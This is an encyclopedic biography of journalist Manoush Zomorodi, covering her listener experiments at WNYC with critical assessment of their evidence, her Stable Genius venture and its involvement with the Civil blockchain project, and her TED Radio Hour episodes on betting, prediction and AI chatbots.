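# Manoush Zomorodi: Career in Radio, Podcasts and Books

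## From news producer to host of Note to Self, up to 2018

Manoush Zomorodi is an American journalist, podcast host and author who reports on how technology changes people's attention, habits and health. Since March 2020 she has hosted *TED Radio Hour*, which NPR produces with TED, a non-profit that stages short talks and publishes the recordings. NPR is the national network of US public radio, which is non-commercial, and local stations make their own shows as well as carrying NPR's. Zomorodi became known at WNYC, New York's public radio station, where she hosted a technology show from 2012 to 2018, first as *New Tech City* and later as *Note to Self*. Three times she asked its listeners to change a habit for a week and report what happened. The first of these experiments led to a book and a widely watched TED talk.

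### BBC News and Reuters

Zomorodi began in the late 1990s as a television and radio producer in the BBC's Washington bureau. In *Interview*, published by the careers website The Muse while she was at WNYC, she said the standard crew then was a producer, a correspondent, a camera operator and a sound recordist. She travelled the United States for five years, covered two presidential elections, and then moved to the BBC's Berlin bureau. She spent "a few years" in Berlin, according to *Manoush Zomorodi*, a biography from Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB. She then worked as a freelance television reporter in New York. The release announcing her promotion at WNYC (2013) also lists work as an anchor for Thomson Reuters Television and as a consultant for non-profits, including Human Rights Watch and the Council on Foreign Relations.

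One foreign assignment comes up repeatedly in Zomorodi's later work. In October 2000, protesters in Belgrade set fire to the parliament and forced out Slobodan Milošević. In her TED talk, *How Boredom Can Lead to Your Most Brilliant Ideas*, Zomorodi said she was among the first people into the city. In an excerpt from her 2026 book *Body Electric*, which Science Friday ran as *Reclaiming health and humanity in a tech-filled life*, she writes that she flew in on a rickety ex-Soviet military jet with a forged visa. She also recalls kidnap training in which instructors pulled a sack over her head and threw her into a van. She tells these stories for comic contrast with her fear of sitting at a desk to write.

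By June 2013 she had also written *Camera Ready: How to Present Your Best Self and Ideas On Air or Online*, a handbook on appearing on camera. In its release, WNYC called it one of Amazon's top-selling journalism books but gave no sales figure.

### New Tech City becomes Note to Self

Zomorodi created the WNYC show in 2012 as a freelancer, together with WNYC's business editor, Charlie Herman. WNYC's *Manoush Zomorodi* page dates the launch post to 10 September 2012. KVCR's *Manoush Zomorodi*, from a Californian station, has her hosting the show from 2013, probably because she became its managing editor on 1 July that year.

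*New Tech City* started as a short weekly item on New York's technology companies. Zomorodi and her colleagues had made three pilots that spring, each with a different tone and format. In a launch note that Talking Biz News reprinted, she promised coverage of high-speed trading, e-books in the classroom and "what's got us staring at our phones all the time". Early segments dealt with Airbnb, violence in video games and the future of libraries, but the show came to focus on phones. Zomorodi told The Muse that the team soon noticed that plenty of outlets covered technology news, while very few shows looked closely at how phones and social media were changing behaviour.

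In April 2015, Zomorodi (2015) complained in *Help us Rename New Tech City* that the name sounded like a show about "infrastructure, subways, and start-ups" and asked listeners for a better one. Listeners sent more than 700 suggestions, and on 26 May she announced the new title in *Welcome to Note to Self* (Zomorodi, 2015). In one episode from the following months, she confronted the maker of a game app that was driving her crazy. Others covered a sexting scandal at a school and what to do about racist "friends" on Facebook.

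### Bored and Brilliant, 2015

The first listener experiment came before the new name and was largely the reason for it. In the TED talk, Zomorodi says she had to prove that she was worth the public radio money WNYC was investing in her. While looking for ideas, she realised that her last good ones had come on long walks before she owned a smartphone. Since then she had filled every gap in the day with the phone.

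WNYC had run similar projects before. Melody Kramer described two of them in a 2015 column for the journalism institute Poynter. In 2013 more than 4,000 people along the East Coast logged the emergence of cicadas, and in early 2014 some 5,000 New Yorkers used an app to track their sleep for two months. The sleep project also brought the station 5,000 email addresses, and its vice president for news, Jim Schachter, told Kramer that this could only be good for loyalty to WNYC. The station therefore had a reason to run such projects regardless of their findings.

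Challenge week ran from 2 to 8 February 2015. Shore Fire Media's *WNYC's New Tech City Launches "Bored And Brilliant"* (2015) set out the tasks in advance:

- Monday: keep the phone put away while walking or in transit.
- Tuesday: take no photographs.
- Wednesday: delete the app that wastes the most time.
- Thursday: set an away message and work offline, if only for an hour.
- Friday: notice one thing you would otherwise have missed.
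- Weekend: get bored, then take on a creative task from the artist Nina Katchadourian.

Two apps, Moment for iPhones and BreakFree for Android phones, tracked how long participants used their phones each day and how often they picked them up. The seven days before challenge week served as the baseline, according to WNYC's *Bored and Brilliant by the Numbers* (2015).

More than 18,000 people signed up. On 11 February, WNYC reported in *Bored and Brilliant* (2015) that average phone use had fallen by six minutes a day, or five percent, from a baseline of two hours, and that pickups had fallen by one a day. Two days earlier, in *Pick Up Your Smartphone Less Often. You Might Think Better*, Graslie (2015) had put the drop in phone use at four minutes. Seven of Graslie's colleagues at NPR's *All Things Considered* had joined in, and some of them spent more time on their phones during challenge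 week than before it.

The survey answers were much more positive than the phone logs. Over 90 percent of those who filled in the closing questionnaire felt that they had cut down "somewhat" or "a lot", and 90 percent felt at least somewhat confident that they could change their habits, up from 80 percent beforehand. In a TED talk two years later, Zomorodi said that ninety percent "cut down on their minutes", but WNYC's figure was the share of survey respondents who felt they had cut down, and the average recorded by the apps had barely changed.

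Even the six-minute drop is uncertain. On 27 January, WNYC's *What 95 Minutes of Phone Time a Day Does to Us* (2015) reported an average of 90 to 100 minutes a day for the 4,600 people then using the apps. Compared with that figure, the 114 minutes of challenge week would be an increase. The most likely explanation is that the group changed as more people installed the apps, but that means the starting point shifted by some 25 minutes in about a week, four times the reported effect.

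The volunteers were also unusual. Of the 1,117 who answered an early survey, 75 percent were women, the average age was 36, and almost 84 percent thought they spent too much time on their phones. The average Moment user outside the project spent about 64 minutes a day on the phone. People tend to join a programme like this when a habit is at its worst, and it often then eases a little by itself. That could partly explain why parents, who started with more phone time than other participants, cut ten minutes while non-parents cut four.

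The challenges had volunteers but no comparison group, so the results can show that something changed among participants but not why. WNYC warned in its tally that the figures are correlations and that reminders from the tracking apps might have caused the changes. The station could have randomly chosen half of the 18,000 people on its list to start two weeks later, then compared the two halves. Not doing so may have been reasonable for a radio show, but it leaves the effect of the challenges unknown.

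The project is better evidence about which challenges people found usable. 88 percent of respondents said they would keep leaving their phone in a pocket. They most often rated deleting an app as the hardest challenge, but half meant to stick with it. People who named gaming among their top three phone activities cut their phone use by 20 minutes a day, the largest drop WNYC reported for any group. The station guessed that the deletion task was responsible.

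### Infomagical, 2016

Participants in the first project also repeatedly complained that there was too much to read and keep up with. Of nearly 2,000 listeners who answered a survey for WNYC's *The Case for Infomagical*, 60 percent called the daily effort of staying up to date "taxing". The follow-up, which ran from 1 to 5 February 2016, therefore dealt with the content on people's phones rather than the time they spent on them.

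Participants first chose one of five goals, such as being more creative or more up to date on the news, to guide what they read and watched that week. The most popular goal, chosen by 31 percent, was to "be more in tune with yourself". Shore Fire Media's *WNYC Studios' "Note to Self" Podcast Presents "INFOMAGICAL"* (2016) lists the daily tasks. Monday's task was to do one thing at a time. Tuesday's was to tidy the apps on their phones, with advice from Marie Kondo, the author of a bestseller on decluttering. Wednesday's was to avoid a meme, trending topic or supposed must-read, and Thursday's was to spend at least seven minutes talking with someone about something they had read, heard or watched. Friday's was to write a personal rule about information.

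This time, WNYC measured results by text message instead of with an app. Every evening it sent participants two texts, one asking whether they had stuck to their goal and the other how overloaded they felt, according to WNYC's *Infomagical* (2016), a page of questions and answers. More than 25,000 people signed up, and WNYC sent 300,000 texts. In WNYC's *What We Learned When 25,000 People Tried to Fight Information Overload* (2016), senior editor John Keefe reported that 40 percent of respondents felt less overloaded on Monday evening and 71 percent did on Friday evening.

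This is weaker evidence than the six-minute result, though it looks much stronger. Everything in it is self-reported, and the last reading fell on a Friday evening, when many people feel less overloaded than on a Monday anyway. Only about half of the participants answered. If none of the others felt any relief, the 71 percent falls to roughly 36 percent of all participants. WNYC acknowledged the problem and pointed out that the response rate held steady through all five days, which helps somewhat, though the same people may not have replied each time.

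Participants rated single-tasking the most popular and effective challenge, Zomorodi told the trade site Journalism.co.uk for *How Note to Self crowdsourced stories about information overload from 30,000 people*. Yet single-tasking was Monday's task, and fewer people felt better on Monday than on any other day. Either the benefits built up over the week or the evening question reflected something other than the day's task. In the same interview Zomorodi called the project "semi-scientific research", which seems about right, and said that the most important thing listeners shared was their stories. They left more than 1,100 voice messages, totalling over 15 hours, and she listened to almost all of them.

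### The Privacy Paradox, 2017

Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" to describe how people tell pollsters that control over their personal information matters a great deal, then hand it over for a free service. The third experiment opened on 30 January 2017 with a quiz that sorted listeners into believers, realists and shruggers. Five days of podcasts, newsletters and tasks followed from 6 to 10 February.

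On the first day, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier explained metadata, which is information such as who made a call or sent a message, when and where, but not its content. Participants also went through their phone settings to see what each app could reach. One of them, Dan Clarkson of Manhattan, told NPR (2017) that he deleted a flashlight app that had access to his microphone, contacts and location. Bolder listeners could install Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and text the show's staff, and hundreds did so that day. Zomorodi passed on a cryptographer's argument that even people with nothing to hide should use it, because an envelope looks suspicious when everyone else sends postcards but not when everyone uses envelopes.

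According to the schedule in Shore Fire Media's *WNYC Studios' "Note to Self" Podcast Presents "THE PRIVACY PARADOX"* (2017), the rest of the week covered how Facebook and advertisers profile people and what privacy is for. Participants then tried to be anonymous for 15 minutes by turning off their phones and avoiding security cameras. On the last day, they wrote their own terms of service for sharing their personal data.

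"Tens of thousands" took part, according to WNYC's *Privacy Paradox* (2017), the post that accompanied the results episode. WNYC surveyed participants before and after, and the share who said they knew how to get more privacy into their lives rose from 43 to 80 percent. Journalism.co.uk's *How WNYC's Note to Self worked with its audience* adds that the share who strongly agreed that data will need regulation rose from 37 to 64 percent, and that 87 percent had learned of privacy invasions they hadn't known about. Seventy percent wanted to push for digital rights, while 7 percent felt like giving up.

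The jump from 43 to 80 percent is the most believable effect in the three projects. The week worked like a short course, and people who finish a course usually know more about its subject. It is hard to think of anything else in early February 2017 that would have nearly doubled the figure. People who lost interest may well have skipped the second survey, so the true rise was probably smaller. People who know how to protect their data also don't necessarily do it. A third of respondents said they would delete a social media profile, but WNYC's figures do not show how many did. Zomorodi was careful when NPR asked whether people had regained control. She thought they had, or "at least they understood what it feels like to have a little control".

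This project was separate from "Breaking the Black Box", a series by the investigative newsroom ProPublica that began in September 2016 with a report on what Facebook knows about its users. Some accounts confuse the two. They are easy to confuse because *Note to Self* and ProPublica held a live event in New York under the "Breaking the Black Box" title on 31 January 2017, a week before the privacy challenges, and the ProPublica reporter Julia Angwin appeared both there and in the challenge week.

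### The book and the TED talk

Zomorodi gave her TED talk in April 2017, and St. Martin's Press published the book, also called *Bored and Brilliant*, in September. In both, she says that when people are bored, their minds wander and a set of brain regions called the default mode network becomes active. She argues that in this state people connect ideas that seemed unrelated, work through nagging problems and plan their lives, and that filling every idle minute with a phone prevents it.

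She relies on interviews with researchers for most of the steps. The psychologist Sandi Mann says daydreaming lets "different connections" form. The neuroscientist Daniel Levitin says each switch of attention uses up some of the brain's limited fuel. Gloria Mark, who studies how people work with computers, found that office workers shift their attention every 45 seconds, compared with every three minutes a decade earlier.

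The other half of the case concerns the attention economy, the business of capturing people's time online and selling it to advertisers. Tristan Harris, a former Google designer, tells Zomorodi that companies like Facebook and Netflix have a thousand engineers working to get more attention from each user. Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook product manager, explains that every time a page loads, an instant auction sets the price of a single ad view. On this account, a person who can't put the phone down is not simply weak-willed, because designers built it to create the urge to keep using it.

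That second half is better supported than the first. The listener experiment never tested whether mind-wandering during dull moments leads to better ideas. It recorded only phone minutes, pickups and participants' reports of how they felt, and Graslie, covering the results for NPR, conceded that creativity is hard to judge. The closest thing to direct evidence in the talk is a University of Southern California study of teenagers who used social media while doing homework or talking with friends. Two years later, they were less imaginative about their own futures and about solving social problems. But the study looked at multitasking, not boredom, and less imaginative teenagers may use their phones more in the first place. On the day the book came out, Zomorodi told listeners in WNYC's *Attention Please* (2017) that together they had found that making room for boredom does let "the brilliance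 in". The data don't support so firm a conclusion. In *Body Electric*, nine years later, she lists the results as better sleep, clearer thinking and moments of unexpected joy, and calls them "small but powerful".

Publishers Weekly's *Bored and Brilliant* (2017) called the book "engaging and provocative" and described its seven-step programme, which closely follows the original week of challenges, as reasonable and easy to carry out. In BookPage's *Step away from the screens* (2017), the reviewer called the book "almost subversive" and said she had deleted Candy Crush from her phone, "for now". Neither review mentioned the six minutes. The talk reached far more people than the trade reviews did. TED's page for *How boredom can lead to your most brilliant ideas* (2017) shows more than 6.6 million views.

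### Awards

Zomorodi won awards both before and after the experiments. Shore Fire Media credits her with three New York Press Club awards in 2014, and *Manoush Zomorodi*, a later biography from Intelligence Squared U.S., lists four. WNYC Studios' *Three Award-Winning Stories* includes her attempt to set up a social network for the neighbours on her block and her visit to a family that ran its household by a method borrowed from software teams. The Alliance for Women in Media, which gives the Gracie Awards, honoured her as a host in 2014 and, according to GPB and Zomorodi's own website, again in 2018. The Academy of Podcasters named *Note to Self* the best technology podcast of 2017, and The Privacy Paradox won a Webby, an award for online work, in 2018. In April of that year, Zomorodi left WNYC to start Stable Genius Productions with Jen Poyant, the executive producer of *Note to Self*.

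## Stable Genius Productions and ZigZag, 2018 to 2021

Zomorodi and Poyant left WNYC during the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In March 2018, newspapers reported that the political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. In *A Note to Note to Self Listeners*, Zomorodi (2018) called the story "the final straw" and said that *Note to Self* had been investigating it well before it broke.

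The letter promised "a couple other reasons" on the new podcast. One was what Zomorodi called a "Me Too situation" at the station, in an early 2019 interview transcribed by the business magazine Worth. Accusations of sexual harassment at WNYC had become public in late 2017, and the ZigZag website credits the #MeToo movement with inspiring the partnership. Zomorodi also told the interviewer how good it felt to make her own editorial and business decisions after years in organisations that didn't let her. These two reasons explain the departure better than the Cambridge Analytica scandal does, since WNYC had let her cover data privacy at length.

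The two women named their company Stable Genius Productions, after a January 2018 tweet in which President Trump called himself "a very stable genius". Its mission was to help people "navigate personal and global change". They planned to test stories on podcast listeners, then build other things from the ones that caught on.

### ZigZag's first season

The company's first podcast, *ZigZag*, began on 14 June 2018 and came out every Thursday that summer. It followed the company's own founding. In the opening episode, *Chapter 1* (2018), a grant the founders were counting on falls through, and they start to doubt that they can be entrepreneurs, journalists and good mothers "without falling off a financial cliff". Then a mysterious funder offers them money with no conditions.

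They talked about their financial strain on the show. When Roman Mars, host of the design podcast *99% Invisible*, asked Zomorodi on air whether she had a year's savings, she said she had perhaps two months' worth left. Hundreds of listeners emailed to ask if the two were all right, and some posted cheques.

Mars had also co-founded Radiotopia, the network that carried *ZigZag*. PRX, a public radio distributor, runs the network for independent producers. Its money comes mainly from donations by tens of thousands of listeners, and also from grants and sponsors. Its shows were getting more than 19 million downloads a month. Membership gave the two-woman company an audience and a share in a working business model. The mysterious funder was Civil, a start-up that wanted to rebuild the news business on a blockchain.

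### How Civil was meant to work

A blockchain is a list of records with identical copies on many computers. Each new batch of entries includes a code calculated from the batch before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain and the other computers reject the change. Bitcoin uses one to record who owns how much of a digital currency. Ethereum, the blockchain Civil chose, can also run small programs, which lets a company issue digital tokens that people can buy, sell or vote with.

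Matthew Iles, a former marketing executive, founded Civil with $5 million from ConsenSys, a blockchain company run by Joe Lubin, one of Ethereum's founders. According to *How Civil Didn't Save Journalism* (Hobbs, 2020), Iles proposed that journalists would own and run their newsrooms, and that the blockchain would hold a permanent record of what they published. The permanent record had some appeal in 2017, when billionaires had recently brought down Gawker and DNAinfo and readers had seen how easily an archive could vanish.

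Civil's token, the CVL, was the means of governing all this:

1. A newsroom that wanted to join signed the Civil Constitution, a document on ethical journalism.
2. People who owned tokens judged the newsroom by that document and voted it in or out. They would also vote on disputes over matters such as corrections.
3. Token-holders who disagreed with a result could appeal to the Civil Council, a panel of media experts.
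4. The Council could overturn the vote, and a large enough majority of token-holders could overrule the Council.

The token was also meant to bring in money. Civil gave its first 14 newsrooms a total of $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, plus tokens. Zomorodi said Stable Genius received half its grant in "real money" and half in tokens. If the public bought CVL and its price rose, the newsrooms' tokens would fund their journalism after the cash ran out. The technology site Recode reported in July 2018 that Civil planned to sell 100 million tokens and hoped they would appreciate as bitcoin had.

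The founders' pitch, as Zomorodi recalled it, was something like Facebook "without the advertising or the creepy data collection". The idea appealed to Zomorodi, who had spent years reporting on both, but she and Poyant replied that they didn't understand it. They decided to take part after hearing about the grant. Other newsrooms reasoned similarly. Shamus Toomey, the editor of Block Club Chicago, knew very little about blockchains and regarded the technology as a potential bonus, according to GIJN's *Can Civil's Blockchain Save Journalism?*.

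### The token sale

Civil's public token sale opened on 18 September 2018 and was due to last two weeks, but Civil extended it to 15 October. CoinDesk's *Media Startup Civil to Issue Refunds as $8 Million Token Sale Fails* reports that Civil sought between $8 million and $24 million. It raised about $1.4 million, roughly three-quarters of which came from its backer ConsenSys, according to Nieman Lab's *Civil's token sale has failed. Now what?* (2018). The public therefore contributed some $350,000, or about 4 percent of the minimum.

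Iles said that nearly 3,000 people had bought tokens, but CJR's *Civil's token sale fails to hit target. What now?* (2018) put the number at a little over 600. Zomorodi spoke of 3,000 who "did sign up", so the larger figure may include people who registered but never completed a purchase.

Buying a token was complicated enough to give many people reason to give up. John Keefe, who had analysed the Infomagical results at WNYC, counted 44 steps, including uploading a passport and a driver's licence. Buyers also had to pass a quiz, which Civil wanted in order to keep speculators out. It covered topics such as the difference between a "hot" and a "cold" wallet, two ways of storing digital currency. Nieman Lab reported that both Zomorodi, whose full-time job at that point was explaining Civil to the public, and its own staff failed the quiz.

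Critics also doubted the idea itself. The Washington Post declined to join because its director of product wasn't sure that readers would understand it. Daniel Sieberg, an executive whom Civil fired around the time of the sale, said the token was "never going to work as a business model". Breaker's *Understanding Civil's Failed Token Sale* objected that the company was attempting to build a payment system, a fact-checking mechanism and a network of newsrooms all at once. The sale also exposed a weakness in the voting scheme. Votes came with tokens, and ConsenSys had bought most of those sold. It promised either not to use its votes or to limit their weight, so the community's ability to govern itself depended on ConsenSys's restraint.

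*ZigZag* had its own conflict of interest. Zomorodi said that most of the 3,000 were *ZigZag* listeners. She didn't explain how she knew, but if she was even roughly right, the show was among Civil's best sales channels while its hosts held tokens whose value depended on the sale. By her account, the hosts were "very, very careful" to tell listeners that they were only documenting an experiment and didn't know whether it would work. She also admitted that they thought for a "hot minute" that they might get rich. Disclosing this let listeners discount what they heard. But as Zomorodi said of The Privacy Paradox, "people will do really weird things if they trust you", and the disclosure can't have stopped some listeners from buying out of loyalty.

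Civil refunded buyers in the first sale, so they lost mainly time. Buyers in the simpler sale of March 2019 did worse, because the token fell 97 percent, from 23 cents at the start to about 0.6 cents by May 2020.

### The end of Civil

ConsenSys kept Civil operating after the failed sale by committing another $3.5 million. Felipe De La Hoz of Documented, a site on immigration in New York, told Hobbs that Civil had expected most of the newsrooms to support themselves within about a year, which he called "basically impossible". Hmm Daily closed in July 2019, and Popula laid off its staff.

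On 2 June 2020, Iles told Poynter (2020) that Civil was shutting down. The immediate cause was its dependence on ConsenSys, which provided almost all its money and was laying people off after the slump in digital currencies. Civil had found nobody to replace it. Vivian Schiller, who had led the non-profit Civil Foundation, called the project "overcomplicated and hard to explain".

Bad timing partly explains the failure, since Civil designed its sale during a boom in digital currencies and held it after the crash. But the design was weak in any market, because newsrooms can take votes from their members without a blockchain, and Hobbs noted that a plug-in for the publishing software WordPress could already create a permanent record of articles. Civil's money helped the newsrooms more than its technology did. Former Denver Post journalists started The Colorado Sun with a grant from Civil, and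 the Sun outlived its funder. Its editor, Larry Ryckman, said it couldn't have got on its feet without the grant.

Zomorodi defended the experiment more than a year before the closure, saying it had got people talking about why journalism struggles to pay for itself. She also thought it was good for the public to learn how a technology works while its builders are still making the basic decisions, which few people had done with the early web. *ZigZag* tried to teach this, once with a sung jingle, "Bitcoin is blockchain's baby".

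### IRL and the last season of Note to Self

Neither the tokens nor the podcast made the founders much money, and Zomorodi took on other hosting work. She became a host of *IRL: Online Life Is Real Life*, a podcast from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. According to Mozilla's *About IRL*, Veronica Belmont hosted the first three seasons, and Zomorodi hosted the fourth and fifth in 2018 and 2019.

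The fourth season, about whether technology could be ethical, opened on 26 November 2018. Mozilla's *Season 4* (2018) lists episodes on a college coffee shop that accepts personal data as payment, on the people who screen violent material for social networks, and on Shoshana Zuboff's argument that companies like Google profit by predicting and shaping behaviour. An episode on decentralising the web featured Maria Bustillos, the founder of Popula.

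*IRL* was a branded podcast, a show that a company pays for to promote its values. Its show notes also promoted products. The notes for an episode on reading overload recommended Pocket, Mozilla's app for saving articles, and Pocket's Nate Weiner was a guest on the episode. The notes for the Zuboff episode suggested a Firefox extension that limits Facebook's tracking. The advice may have been sound, but it came from a company with browsers to promote. In June 2019, Mozilla's Mark Surman was a guest on *ZigZag*.

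WNYC meanwhile ran old episodes of *Note to Self* under the label "Best of" until late June 2018 and promised that the show would return. It returned in April 2019 as a co-production of WNYC Studios and Stable Genius, with Zomorodi now an outside partner. The show also had a new distributor, Luminary, a start-up that charged for podcasts. It offered more than 40 exclusive shows without advertising, according to Nieman Lab's *Luminary has 100 million, some top talent and a mission* (2019).

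The new season began with an episode about children and screens. In another episode, the computer scientist Cal Newport recommended giving up all optional technology for 30 days, which was much more than Zomorodi's own experiments had required. She explained why she had reservations about his method.

The Stable Genius Productions website describes the season as the show's last and as available only on Luminary, but WNYC's free feed also carried at least four of the new episodes. A subscription service suited *Note to Self* poorly because the show's listener experiments had depended on letting anyone join for free.

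### The partnership ends

The first three seasons of *ZigZag* were about the blockchain venture. The fourth, which ran through most of 2019, was about other people's working lives. Its guests included Dan Price, a chief executive who cut his own pay to raise his employees', and Grace Bonney, who was closing her successful design site on instinct. Early that year, Stable Genius received its first inquiry from a possible buyer, which Zomorodi described with some surprise ("What's to acquire?").

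No sale followed. In *End of a Partnership*, released on 7 May 2020, the founders told listeners that financial and parenting pressures during the pandemic had forced them to part. Advertising had dried up, and the company couldn't afford to continue with both of them. Zomorodi had started at *TED Radio Hour* two months earlier. Poyant left in June to run podcasts at 10% Happier, a meditation company, and Zomorodi kept the Stable Genius name and *ZigZag*.

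That same spring, Zomorodi won the 2020 Webby for best podcast host for her work on the fourth season. The *ZigZag* and Stable Genius websites both attribute the award to *ZigZag*, though biographies often list it beside her job at *TED Radio Hour* without naming the show it was for. In 2018, the year she and Poyant started Stable Genius, Fast Company put her on its list of the 100 Most Creative People in Business.

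### ZigZag with TED

*ZigZag* returned in July 2020 as a TED podcast, with Zomorodi as its only host. The fifth season no longer covered the finances of Stable Genius's founders. It consisted of six profiles of people trying to change business or their own industry, including Eric Ries, who was starting a new stock exchange, and Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who founded her firm after being targeted by a stalker.

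The sixth season, *The ZigZag Project*, began in March 2021 and brought back the listener experiment in another form. Its aim was to help people at a turning point bring their work into line with their values. About 150 volunteers tested the programme beforehand. Each of the six episodes then came with a written task:

- Assess your values, frustrations and dreams in an anonymous questionnaire.
- Set aside time to work out what you want, following a method from Priya Parker, a specialist in conflict resolution.
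- Collect every idea for a next move, "no matter how weird".
- Match the ideas to your values and consider what you might have to give up.
- Choose possible paths and test them.
- Put the plan in a calendar and fill in a second survey.

The project asked much more of people than leaving a phone in a pocket, and its outcome was harder to measure. Two surveys a few months apart can show whether participants feel clearer about their careers, but a better job may take years to find, and many people were rethinking their work in spring 2021 regardless of the podcast. The ZigZag website promotes the project with three enthusiastic comments from listeners, which are all about thinking more clearly or finally making time to do so and don't mention a new job.

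The last step, which was also the final episode of *ZigZag*, featured the politician and activist Stacey Abrams on keeping to long-term goals. Podstatus' *ZigZag*, a listing of the show's feed, lists 74 episodes, the last released on 3 June 2021.

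## TED Radio Hour and its programmes on AI, 2020 to 2026

On 5 November 2019, NPR and TED announced that Zomorodi, who was still running Stable Genius with Poyant, would take over *TED Radio Hour*. The weekly programme combines recorded TED talks with new interviews with the speakers. It began in 2012 on 76 stations, with Alison Stewart as host. Guy Raz took over in 2013 and announced in July 2019 that he was leaving. By then he had hosted 155 episodes and interviewed nearly 750 TED speakers, and more than 600 public radio stations carried the show, according to NPR's *Manoush Zomorodi Will Be The New Host Of TED Radio Hour* (2019).

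NPR and TED already knew her work. Her TED talk had passed three million views, and she had filled in for Raz that summer on an episode about teaching. NPR's head of programming, Anya Grundmann, praised her "passionate curiosity" about what technology does to people and said she could explain difficult ideas clearly. Zomorodi called hosting the show "one of the best jobs in radio/podcasting".

The only audience figures from the time are rankings, which don't show how many people listened. The measurement company Podtrac ranked the show among the ten most-listened-to podcasts in September 2019, according to Current's *NPR names next 'TED Radio Hour' host*. In early 2020 it ranked 17th with Podtrac and 16th on iTunes, according to Romano's *New "TED Radio Hour" Host Manoush Zomorodi Brings Audio Experience, Fresh Ideas*.

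### What changed under Zomorodi

Zomorodi's first episodes went out in March 2020, as the coronavirus was shutting down the United States. She told Ideastream, Cleveland's public broadcaster, that people came to the show for "the 30,000-feet perspective" rather than the latest news. She said the programme would sound much as it had under Raz, and that the main difference would be "me, frankly", a middle-aged woman with two children who tried to ask what listeners were about to wonder.

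Zomorodi announced one change of method. Raz's episodes had grouped talks under a theme, and she wanted each hour to have less of a theme and "more of a thesis". The number of guests also seems to have fallen. Raz's episodes averaged almost five speakers, whereas Zomorodi's programmes on AI have had at most three main guests, and one spent the whole hour with a single executive. Having fewer guests gives her more time to question each one.

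Some of Raz's staff stayed on when Zomorodi became host. Sanaz Meshkinpour, a producer in Raz's first season, now edits the show and shares the editing credit with Zomorodi on many episodes. Katie Monteleone, who produced several of the AI episodes, joined as an intern in January 2019 and became a full-time producer that October, according to NPR's *A tech CEO and a psychologist weigh in on AI chatbots*.

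Technology became a regular subject on NPR's *TED Radio Hour* but did not dominate the show. The episodes and segments on WNYC's page for the show cover lasting love, friendship, playgrounds, science misinformation and whether technology could translate wolf howls. Zomorodi also used the show to launch *Body Electric*, her series on what screens and sitting do to the body. Paying subscribers now get bonus episodes and no sponsor messages.

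In 2023 the programme won the Ambie, a podcast industry award, for best knowledge, science or tech podcast, according to UALR Public Radio's biography of Zomorodi. It had been nominated in the same category the year before.

### How an hour is put together

The episode of 12 June 2026, NPR's *How predictions took over our lives* (2026), opens with Brendan Dwyer, who studies sports fans at Virginia Commonwealth University. He recalls finding his students shouting at a laptop during the 2022 World Cup match between Morocco and Belgium. They had bet on the number of corner kicks, and afterwards they remembered the corners but not who had won. After clips of betting advertisements and technology executives, Zomorodi asks what people lose "when we model, price and place bets on our future", and each of the three guests addresses part of that question.

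Within each segment, the producers cut between the guest's TED talk, Zomorodi's narration and a new interview. In his talk, Dwyer says that Americans spent just under $5 billion on sports betting in 2017 and $150 billion in 2024, and that 37 states had legalised it since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018. Zomorodi adds in her narration that two more states have legalised it since he spoke. The spending comparison probably exaggerates the growth, because the 2017 figure almost certainly includes only legal bets, and Dwyer says that Americans had long bet with bookies and in bars.

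When Dwyer describes in the interview how betting has changed the sport, Zomorodi asks whether that is bad, since "we could all use a little pleasure these days". He concedes that the money creates jobs for his students and that most bettors keep their spending under control. He limits his concern to people aged 18 to 24, who are often overconfident and impulsive and see betting as a way to earn money. In his talk, he made the broader claim that sport has "lost the meaning" by monetising the moment.

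Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, then applies the question to AI. She calls machine learning, the method behind current AI systems, a prediction machine because it projects past data onto new cases. Unlike a weather forecast, a prediction about a person can change what it predicts, and with it that person's life. If an insurer predicts that a customer will fall ill and raises the premium, the stress may help to make the customer ill. If every employer uses the same software and it rejects an applicant, the applicant stays out of work and the software looks accurate. Véliz sees the same mechanism when executives call an AI future inevitable. She describes people as "obeying" when they believe the executives and buy the product out of fear of missing out.

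Zomorodi put several objections to her:

- More information should lead to better choices. Véliz answered that predictions aren't facts, and that adding hay to a haystack doesn't help anyone find the needle.
- Developers can check their models for bias. Véliz said that no algorithm can be unbiased if the data come from an unequal society.
- Some AI tools are genuinely useful, unlike the metaverse, the virtual world that Mark Zuckerberg once promised. Véliz agreed that the use matters, and praised AI that searches for new antibiotics because people then test whether the molecules work.

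Zomorodi should have asked a harder question about one of Véliz's examples. Véliz says that someone who is refused a loan for having too little in the bank can dispute the figure, while nobody can disprove a prediction that they won't repay. But a bank that requires a minimum balance is also predicting who will repay. Its rule is easier to see and challenge, which suggests that the problem is hidden criteria more than prediction.

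The last guest, the journalist Simone Stolzoff, discusses what listeners can do about uncertainty. He argues that people with a few fixed points in their lives cope better when the rest is unsettled. His segment includes a second TED talk, by Max Hawkins, a former Google employee who wrote a program to send him to random places in San Francisco and later, for two years, let a computer choose which city he lived in.

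### Sherry Turkle and Mustafa Suleyman

Two years earlier, in July 2024, Zomorodi began a long conversation about chatbots with Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It opened in an episode of NPR's *Body Electric* (2024), and the question in the episode's title was why anyone should care that a bot relationship isn't real if it feels real. A full-hour programme, NPR's *How our relationships are changing in the age of "artificial intimacy"* (2024), followed on 2 August and also featured Artur Sychov, founder of the virtual-world company Somnium Space.

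Turkle uses the term "artificial intimacy" for machines that claim to care about their users as well as to be intelligent. She told Zomorodi about a man in a stable marriage who had started texting an avatar that appeared on screen as a young woman. His wife was busy with work and the children. The avatar always seemed interested, always agreed with him and flirted, and he felt free to tell it things he told nobody else. Turkle objects that he risked nothing. In her view, empathy grows out of vulnerability, and friction helps make people close. She calls what the avatar offers "pretend empathy", because "there is nobody home", and fears that people will start to judge human relationships by what machines can provide.

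Turkle told Zomorodi that her method was "just to listen to people", a remark that MIT News reprints. Listening is a good way to find out what the man felt and why, but it can't show how common such attachments are or whether they damage marriages. By Turkle's account, he felt that something had gone out of his life before he met the avatar, so his attachment to it may have been a symptom of the distance at home rather than its cause.

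On 20 December 2024, Zomorodi devoted an hour to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in NPR's *What one founder's past says about AI's future* (2024). Suleyman had helped start a youth hotline and then the AI company DeepMind. Zomorodi (2024) called DeepMind one of the first AI companies. Six days later, NPR corrected this to one of the first companies working on artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of task.

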